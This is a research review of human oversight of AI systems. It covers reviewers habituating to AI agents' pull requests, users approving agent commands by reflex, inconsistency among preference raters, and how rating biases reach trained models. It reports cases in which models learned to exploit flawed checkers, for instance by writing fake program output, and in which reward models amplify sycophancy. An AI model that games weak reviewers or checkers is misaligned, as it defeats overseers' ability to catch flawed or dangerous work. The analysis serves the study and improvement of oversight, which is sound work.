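From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves, the approval rate rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Both figures describe the same trend, since a steady 14.5-point climb would produce a gap of about 8 points between the halves.

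About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. Much of this variation is probably chance, because the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. With eight or nine reviews in each half, chance alone could easily move one person's approval rate by 20 points. The average shift is much too large to be chance, but records like these can't show which reviewers really changed.

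Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests. A reviewer with a constant 42% approval rate would approve five in a row only about 1.4% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence of a slow drift towards approval, but little evidence of what happens after a long unbroken run of good outputs.

### Did the reviewers change, or did the code?

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, in which reviewers inspect code less closely after repeated good experiences. They also consider that reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, or that a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval.

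A separate model for each of 343 reviewers predicted approval from the number of reviews the person had done and the date, to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Experience predicted approval, while the date contributed little. But a person's experience always increases with the date, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two well. Comparing people who started at different times would be a better test. If the agents' code had improved, people who started in June should have approved more from the outset than people who started in January.

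The median pull request size stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. Size is a poor measure of quality, though, since a 50-line change can be good or bad.

The most informative check uses 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. The approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient in general. However, better agent code would produce the same pattern as habituation. The decline for human work also needs explaining. One possibility is that agents took over the easy jobs, leaving human pull requests that were harder to approve.

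Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), which suggests the reviewers had changed. But these averages come from only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and all the main agents received updates during 2025.

The drop in comments is the main evidence for habituation. People whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer line comments per review, while people whose rate stayed about the same wrote no fewer. But approvals need no comments, whereas reviewers who withhold approval normally explain why. If approvals never carried line comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost the whole drop. If approvals instead averaged 0.3 comments, the rise would still account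 for about two-thirds. Comparing only reviews with the same outcome would show whether reviewers had become less thorough, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them. The records don't show when reviewers started reading, so the claim about reading time is a guess.

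### Reviewers who learn to use the agent

Experience could also raise approvals by improving the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent its task. With practice, these developers may write clearer instructions and learn which tasks the agent does well. Their approval rates would then rise even if they reviewed the code just as carefully.

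Later bugs would show better than approvals whether reviewers had become careless. If they had, a growing share of the changes they approved should have needed repairs, whereas that share should have stayed level or fallen if the agents or their instructions had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests on GitHub with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human work. They see this as the opposite of habituation. But both trends could be real, because more pull requests may have received a review while each reviewer became more willing to approve. The two studies also cover different periods, as Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025.

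In Agarwal and colleagues' data, whether agents' pull requests receive more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. This suggests that reviewers weren't approving AI-generated code automatically, although worse code would also need more rounds.

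Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation. Neither paper tests these measures. Rotation should help if reviewers become careless with experience, but it would do harm if experience teaches them what to look for.

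Checking long runs of approvals would often single out reviewers who simply receive good code. A reviewer who correctly approves 95% of changes has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. A second check of randomly chosen approvals would show how many of each reviewer's approvals were mistakes.

### Approving 97% of commands

Users approve a programming agent's individual commands at much higher rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

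A high approval rate alone can't show that. Let *p* be the share of commands that a user ought to refuse, *M* the miss rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = *pM* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. A user who catches all of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the others approves 97% of commands. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but misses 97% of the dangerous ones.

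The change from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Refusals fell by more than half, but newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, and the two figures may cover different users.

The approval rate also leaves out many decisions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. If users had exempted only the safest commands, or if the least patient users had switched the prompts off, users should have refused more of the remaining prompts. The 97% approval rate may therefore understate how readily users as a whole let commands through.

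Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This is good evidence that a fixed habit of saying "yes" to whatever the agent asks doesn't explain the 97%. It doesn't show that users neglect the commands, because there are other reasons to reject plans more often. A plan covers a whole task and can be wrong in many ways, including being sensible but not what the user wanted. Rejecting it is also an easy way to steer the agent before it starts work, while refusing a command interrupts work in progress.

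Measuring how often users overlook dangerous commands requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval failed to stop some harmful actions, although users' own rules may have let some through without a prompt. The figures don't give a miss rate because they leave out the harmful actions that users refused.

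### What programmers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews suggest several reasons for this. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and also said there were too many to go through. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Of these reasons, only the first person's loss of concern sounds like the effect of a run of good outputs. In the survey, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably.

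People also say they review selectively. About 77% report looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. This saves effort and may catch most dangerous commands, but it depends on the danger being visible at a glance. A command that looks routine but deletes the wrong folder would get the least scrutiny.

These answers probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. In another part of the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permission requests, but only 48% said they read them carefully. The participants were volunteers who chose from statements written by the researchers, so response sets could also have biased the survey itself.

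One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than asking them about every action did. They set most of the rules to "ask", so the prompts came back, and they approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

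Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that infers what a user wants from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure. According to Anthropic's account from early 2026, when its automated check let a dangerous action through, the check had sometimes treated the user's approval of a similar action as consent, so one careless approval can let through more than one command.

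### Scoring similar prompts twice

Rating datasets offer another kind of evidence, because the same person sometimes rates nearly the same thing twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two datasets. One was PRISM, which contains feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

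Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

The PRISM figure probably overstates how unstable people's judgments are. The researchers matched the prompts, but people were rating the chatbot's answers, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Of 136 inconsistent pairs the researchers examined further, only 65 had identical answers. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), but an appendix reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold.

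Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 136 pairs because their scores differed. In 44 of them, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These ratings are unstable, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so readers can't tell how common such cases are.

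The PluriHarms comparison is cleaner, though it rests on only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three, 29% of people's paired scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. Even their equivalence is debatable, because one pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app and only one version added "without exploiting them".

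### What unstable answers can't reveal

Acquiescence can make a rater look more reliable. Someone who gives every answer 90 out of 100 will pass any consistency test based on repeated items. A company that removed its least consistent raters could therefore end up with a larger share of yes-sayers. Rewording the question helps detect them only if the new version reverses the meaning. A yes-sayer would agree with both of the questions that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing, "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?"

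The analysis also hides order effects, because it uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction. If half the raters score an item 20 points higher the second time and half score it 20 points lower, their answers are unstable but show no general drift. If everyone scores it 20 points higher, there is a strong drift. The average size of the difference is 20 points in both cases. Subtracting the first score from the second and keeping the sign would give an average of 0 in the first case and 20 in the second.

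Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 identical pairs to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting. Such people are probably the most susceptible to response sets, so unstable answers suggest where order or wording might matter. But unstable answers don't show that order or wording had an effect, because inattention or a changed standard could produce the same scores.

### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

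Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than more consistent ones. For this comparison they used a different measure, calculated for each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater might score an innocent prompt about child safety 20, a borderline one 50 and a dangerous one 80. Another rater, alarmed by the subject, might give all three about 85. The second rater would probably count as more consistent and also have the higher average. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect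 whether people react to the subject or to the particular request.

According to the abstract, leaving out the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to be the sum of two smaller ones in the appendix. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts (7.3%) when they drew five from the less consistent half.

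Some verdicts would flip even with a random half of the raters. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to have intermediate levels of harm, where five people can easily split three to two either way. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts a random half would change, so the effect of consistency could be well below 11.3%. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a trained model.

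Screening raters by background wouldn't help much, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio.

### Stress as a source of drift

Raters' preferences might also change over weeks or months. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress leads raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice. The evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

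Only one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions directly concerns the raters. They predict that a rater's preference for comforting answers should grow with the time that person has spent on distressing material. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. The other four predictions concern trained models, which should, for example, be unusually comforting about grief but not about factual questions.

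The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures of comforting language work, but not whether tired or distressed raters caused a comforting style. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings used to train this model, so a change in style would be at most indirect evidence of what human raters prefer.

The proposal is more useful for identifying what data is missing. Preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but they rarely record what a person had judged earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. Timestamps can partly make up for this, since a long pause probably marks the end of a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose calculating the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent items. The same method would work for runs of good outputs, using the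 share of good answers among the last 20.

They would consider the hypothesis weaker if preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes. This is a sensible standard for any claim that raters have drifted, because a better model or a new guideline could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the raters.

### What a dataset needs to record

Public rating datasets seldom contain enough information to separate these explanations. The table lists what a company would need to record.

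| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Rater identity | Whether individuals changed or different people did the later ratings |
| Position of each item, with the items before it | Whether a judgment depends on its place in the session or on the preceding outputs |
| Session length and breaks | Whether misses rise with time worked, and whether rest reduces them |
| Exact question wording and answer layout | Whether people say "yes" more often than a reversed question would imply |
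| Repeated items, with both positions | Whether the same rater's answers are stable, and which way they drift |
| Items with known answers | How many flaws people miss and how many good outputs they flag |
| Versions of the model and guidelines | Whether the outputs or the rules changed, as opposed to the raters |

Most of these records are easy to keep. PRISM links each rating to a pseudonym, so researchers can follow a person's answers without knowing who they are. If researchers also have the order of each person's ratings and an independent measure of quality, they can run the lag regression described earlier.

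Some records are useful only if the company also varies the task. The stored question wording can reveal acquiescence only if some raters answer the reversed question, and the stored item positions are informative only if raters see the items in different orders.

Repeated items cost more because people have to rate them again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful raters. A person who answers consistently on 16 out of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from about 56% to 94%.

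A rater who sees an item a second time is further into the sequence and may also remember the item. If raters catch a flaw at position 10 but not when the item reappears at position 80, they might be tired, or they might have recognized the item and skipped over it. Showing the item to other raters for the first time at position 80 would help separate these explanations.

For approval prompts, a company should record how long each prompt stayed on the screen before the user answered, and which commands ran without a prompt because of an earlier rule. Without the second record, a user who turns off prompts for a thousand commands and refuses one of the remaining ten will appear to refuse 10% of all commands.

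## Models of how biased ratings reach a trained system

Training on biased ratings doesn't always produce an equally biased model. Some rating habits cancel out, some turn into random noise, and a few have a larger effect on the model than they had on the ratings. The outcome depends mainly on how developers collect the ratings and whether the habit favors a recognizable kind of response. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, because few researchers have trained models on ratings with a known human bias.

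### What cancels in a comparison

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single number, its reward. In the form that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give for reward models, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Raters choose each response 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal, and choose the one with the higher reward 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

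Suppose a generous rater overvalues every response by *g*. The difference between responses A and B becomes (*r*_A + *g*) − (*r*_B + *g*) = *r*_A − *r*_B, so the generosity has no effect on the choice. For the same reason, the data determine rewards only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

Comparing two responses cancels out a rater's generosity only if the same rater judges both and is equally generous to each. Lambert describes making comparisons from separate scores by pairing the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. If a generous rater gave response A a 4 and a strict rater gave response B a 3, A wins the pair even if B is better. A rater who gives every response a 5 supplies no comparisons because all the scores are tied.

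### A lean towards the first response

A preference for one side of the screen doesn't cancel, because it helps only one of the two responses. If *b* is the strength of the lean, then

*P*(first preferred to second) = σ(*r*_first − *r*_second + *b*)

If two responses are equally good and the lean is 0.4, the first wins σ(0.4), or 60%, of the time. Statisticians have long used this extra term for sports and taste tests. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes it as a home-field advantage, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits an equivalent version to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

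A standard reward model scores each response separately, without information about which side of the screen it appeared on. If the company places responses at random, raters' lean toward the first response helps every kind of response equally often. But if the company always puts its newest model's response first, the reward model can learn to add as much as 0.4 to a response's score for whatever distinguishes that model's style.

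Showing each pair both ways round and averaging the results gives

½[σ(*d* + *b*) + σ(*d* − *b*)]

where *d* is the true difference in reward. When *d* is 0, the two terms add up to 1, so the average is exactly 50%. For unequal responses the correction is close but not exact.

| True difference in reward | Better response wins, no lean | Lean of 0.4, sides swapped | Lean of 2, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
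| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.4% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.4% | 74.1% |

With a lean of 0.4, a true difference of 1 looks like 0.96. With a lean of 2, it looks like 0.45, because raters often choose a side instead of a response. Swapping never makes the worse response look like the better one, but it doesn't prevent this shrinkage. A company can avoid the shrinkage by estimating *b* from all its comparisons and subtracting it. If some raters lean left and others right, it would need a separate estimate for each rater. Since raters seem to have little shared preference for a side, random placement is probably enough in most projects.

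Reward models can also have a position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports deviations of 2% to 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. This is a different kind of position, inside the text the model reads, so this result isn't evidence that the models learned a bias from human raters.

### When people judge one response at a time

When a rater gives a single output a thumbs-up or an approval, there is no second response to subtract, so the rater's generosity doesn't cancel out. If a rater approves a borderline output half the time, adding 1 to that rater's generosity on the log-odds scale raises the approval rate to 73%, and a better output could produce the same record. Lambert mentions a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that learns directly from single judgments like these.

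A company may also keep the approved outputs and train a model to imitate them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and raters reject 2% of the good ones. The table compares raters who catch 60% of the flaws with raters who catch 20%.

| | Catch 60% | Catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved | 931 | 931 |
| Flawed outputs approved | 20 | 40 |
| Total approved | 951 | 971 |
| Flawed share of approved outputs | 2.1% | 4.1% |

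Without review, 5% of the training examples would be flawed. The second group of raters approves more outputs but barely lowers that share.

Generosity does less damage if the company uses approvals as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries several responses to the same request and learns from those that score above their average. In Rad, Filom and colleagues' *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical model of this process, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

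*J* = share of good outputs approved − share of flawed outputs approved

If *J* is positive, the share of flawed outputs shrinks towards zero, and errors in the ratings only slow this down. If *J* is negative, the share grows towards one. In the example, *J* is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 for the careful raters and 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 for the others. Training on either group's ratings would reduce the share of flawed outputs, though by Rad and colleagues' formula the second group's ratings would do so about 2.5 times more slowly at first. Pure yes-saying can't make *J* negative. For example, a rater who changes half of all rejections to approvals, for good and bad outputs alike, halves *J*.

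This reassuring result assumes that raters are equally likely to miss any flawed output. If they nearly always miss one kind of flaw, the model can learn to produce that kind.

### Independent errors and shared ones

Random errors can do little harm to training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and reversed every test result for some groups of its attempts. When they reversed 20% of the groups, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score after training without errors, although the data were also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. At 40%, the score fell substantially. They drew new random errors each time, so they didn't test a checker that consistently makes the same mistakes.

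In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect a model trained on arithmetic problems. Random errors and consistent wrong rejections only delayed learning. Consistent wrong approvals were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program output with an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The collapse could happen even when the checker initially made few wrong approvals, because the model learned to trigger more of them.

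These were automatic checkers, and the models were small (1.7 and 7 billion parameters). Still, human raters who tend to overlook errors in confidently worded answers have a similar weakness, and a model could learn to exploit it.

When raters err independently, a majority vote catches more flaws than a single rater only if each rater catches more than half of them. If each catches 60%, a majority vote of three catches 65% and a majority vote of 25 catches about 85%. But if each catches only 20%, a majority vote of three catches about 10%, fewer than one rater alone. Rejecting an output whenever any of the three objects would catch 49%, but would raise wrong rejections from 2% to about 6%. As with double reading, neither rule helps if all three raters miss the same flaws.

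Collecting more preference ratings reduces random error but not bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but a fifth of the ratings come from people under stress, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response. If the other raters are evenly split, that response is chosen 53% of the time instead of 50%. The standard error is about 5 points with 100 independent ratings and half a point with 10,000, but the expected result is 53% in both cases.

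Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use these figures as an illustration. They distinguish this shared shift from a second problem, which is that raters who work under the same conditions may make similar errors. The effective number of independent raters is

*N* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *N* is the number of raters, *n* is the size of each group working together and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The correlation makes the result less precise but doesn't move its average. Nobody has measured it among people who rate chatbots.

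### How training can enlarge a small bias

A preference of 53% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. When developers train the language model on these rewards, they add a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favored response by

exp(reward difference / *λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely now appear 77% and 23% of the time. A weaker penalty would widen the gap. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the effect also depends on what other responses the model could give.

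Training can amplify a rater bias in this way only if the bias favors something the reward model can detect, such as comforting language or a confident tone. A preference for one side of the screen doesn't meet this condition if the company places the responses at random. If raters become more lenient after seeing good outputs, the effect would also mostly become noise in a shuffled set of comparisons, but it could still lead them to approve more flawed outputs when building a set of approved ones.

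Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this kind of amplification in four reward models. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, structure or jargon. The five features they tested had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models therefore relied on features that people, if anything, slightly disliked when little else differed.

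The remedy was to train the models on extra pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to show more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though it rose slightly for structure and for flattery. A company could use this method against a preference for confident wording, but it wouldn't help with a habit that depends on the order of items, because the text would contain no feature to rewrite.

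### Models trained on different rating forms

Kern and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the layout of a rating form affects a trained model. They used labels from the five screen designs described earlier to train BERT, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, to recognize hate speech and offensive language. Each design supplied three labels for each of the same 2,250 tweets. They trained ten models per design and tested them on another 750 tweets, using labels from all five designs.

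The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets that raters flagged and its accuracy on tweets they didn't. It also reports ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a flagged tweet higher than an unflagged one, which doesn't depend on the model's cutoff.

| Design used for training | Hate speech: balanced accuracy | Hate speech: ROC-AUC | Offensive language: balanced accuracy | Offensive language: ROC-AUC |
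|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one screen | 69.0% | 0.806 | 77.2% | 0.846 |
| B: two screens, hate speech first | 70.4% | 0.803 | 79.2% | 0.866 |
| C: two screens, offensive language first | 68.1% | 0.800 | 80.2% | 0.862 |
| D: two passes, hate speech first | 70.1% | 0.801 | 79.7% | 0.857 |
| E: two passes, offensive language first | 69.6% | 0.794 | 79.4% | 0.863 |

Asking about hate speech second (design C) instead of first (design B) reduced the model's balanced accuracy for hate speech by 2.3 points but barely changed its ROC-AUC. Question order may therefore have affected the model's cutoff more than its ability to distinguish hateful tweets from others, much as a human rater's criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same.

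For offensive language, models trained on labels from the single screen did worst on both measures. They did worst even when tested on single-screen labels, so the gap isn't just a mismatch between training and test labels. More generally, models did no better on labels from their own form than on labels from the others, though one might have expected them to if each had learned the quirks of its form.

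The models also made somewhat different predictions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on offensive language was 0.68 to 0.75 between the single-screen models and those from the other four designs, and 0.86 to 0.90 among those four. For hate speech, agreement between models from different designs was 0.75 to 0.84. The raters' majority labels had agreed much less (0.48 to 0.60), so training seems to have averaged out much of the noise. Kern and colleagues don't report how well two models trained on the same design agree, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement came from the designs.

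This is an early result from 2023 on small models that classify tweets. A larger model might reproduce the raters' habits more faithfully, or it might depend on them less because it has already learned more about hate speech. No one seems to have since run the same kind of test on a large language model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) supports the general point that feedback reflects the interface as well as people's preferences, but it concerns sequences of decisions, not chatbot answers. Kern and colleagues found no clearly best design and recommend using several, so that no single form shapes all the data.

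### Trusting some annotations less than others

Another approach is to leave the form alone and give doubtful ratings less weight in training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with one more term:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*β*(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The term *β* is called rationality and measures how closely a choice follows the rewards. When A's reward is 1 higher, a *β* of 1 gives a 73% preference for A and a *β* of 0.1 gives 52%, so a choice with a low *β* tells the reward model very little. Developers usually use the same *β* for every rating. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

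*β* = σ(*k*(*θ* − *D*))

An AI judge reads the request, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates *D*, the probability that a cognitive bias affected the choice. The threshold *θ* sets how high *D* must be to reduce the rating's weight, *β*, and *k* sets how sharply the weight then falls. For example, if *θ* is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a rating with a *D* of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, while one with a *D* of 0.8 gets 0.05.

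The study tested this on two sets of questions, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They were designed to provoke errors such as the gambler's fallacy and anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first piece of information. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The study used simulated raters rather than people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

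On the larger set, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% of the time after training with a fixed *β*, and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjusted *β*. Training with the fixed *β* enlarged the error rate, from 75% in the labels to about 98% in the model's answers.

With three wrong labels for every right one, the reward model will favor the correct answer only if a right label has more than three times the weight of a wrong one. The weights of 0.95 and 0.05 in the example above easily meet this condition. If the judge were less certain and gave *D* values of 0.45 and 0.55, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the reward model would still favor the wrong answer.

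The method therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed *β*, it improved the model's accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by a point at most for the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate. The researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge on the larger set, and chose *θ* and *k* using questions with known answers. A company would need similar examples of its own raters' biases.

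If the judge can recognize the better answer so reliably, the company might do just as well by training on the judge's choices alone. The main comparisons, with fixed and random values of *β*, don't test this.

Horter and colleagues assume people have true preferences that bias sometimes hides, and they acknowledge that letting an AI decide when this has happened risks paternalism. An AI that shares the raters' bias would also give biased ratings full weight.

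The method as it stands is poorly suited to acquiescence and order effects. The judge checks the content of the chosen response for bias, but a rater's habit of picking the first response leaves no sign in the text. The judge would also need the response's position and the rater's recent answers. Even then, if all raters shared the same bias, there would be no unaffected ratings to favor, and lowering *β* equally for every rating would only change the scale of the rewards. Swapping the positions of the responses or estimating the bias directly would work better.

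### The missing study

No study seems to have traced the effects of acquiescence or item order from human raters to the behavior of a large language model. Researchers have tested parts of this path, mostly for other biases.

The closest model, by Shapira and colleagues, covers sycophancy. They prove that, under idealized conditions, a reward model will favor agreeing with a user's mistaken belief if raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing response are positive on average. Raters can favor agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. If they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative, because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the other nine.

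They then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt with publicly available reward models. For 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This links reward scores to behavior, but the researchers didn't study the people whose ratings had trained the reward models.

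The behavior of existing models is weak evidence about whether raters' biases reach them. Braun found that models lean towards "no" in English, which suggests that they haven't simply inherited human yes-saying. But models learn from many sources, and another influence could have outweighed it. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that leaving out inconsistent raters can change majority labels, but did not establish how this affects a trained model.

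Outside researchers also lack the data to trace a finished model's behavior back to the human ratings used to train it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert also lists how repetitive labeling changes a rater's own preferences as an open question.
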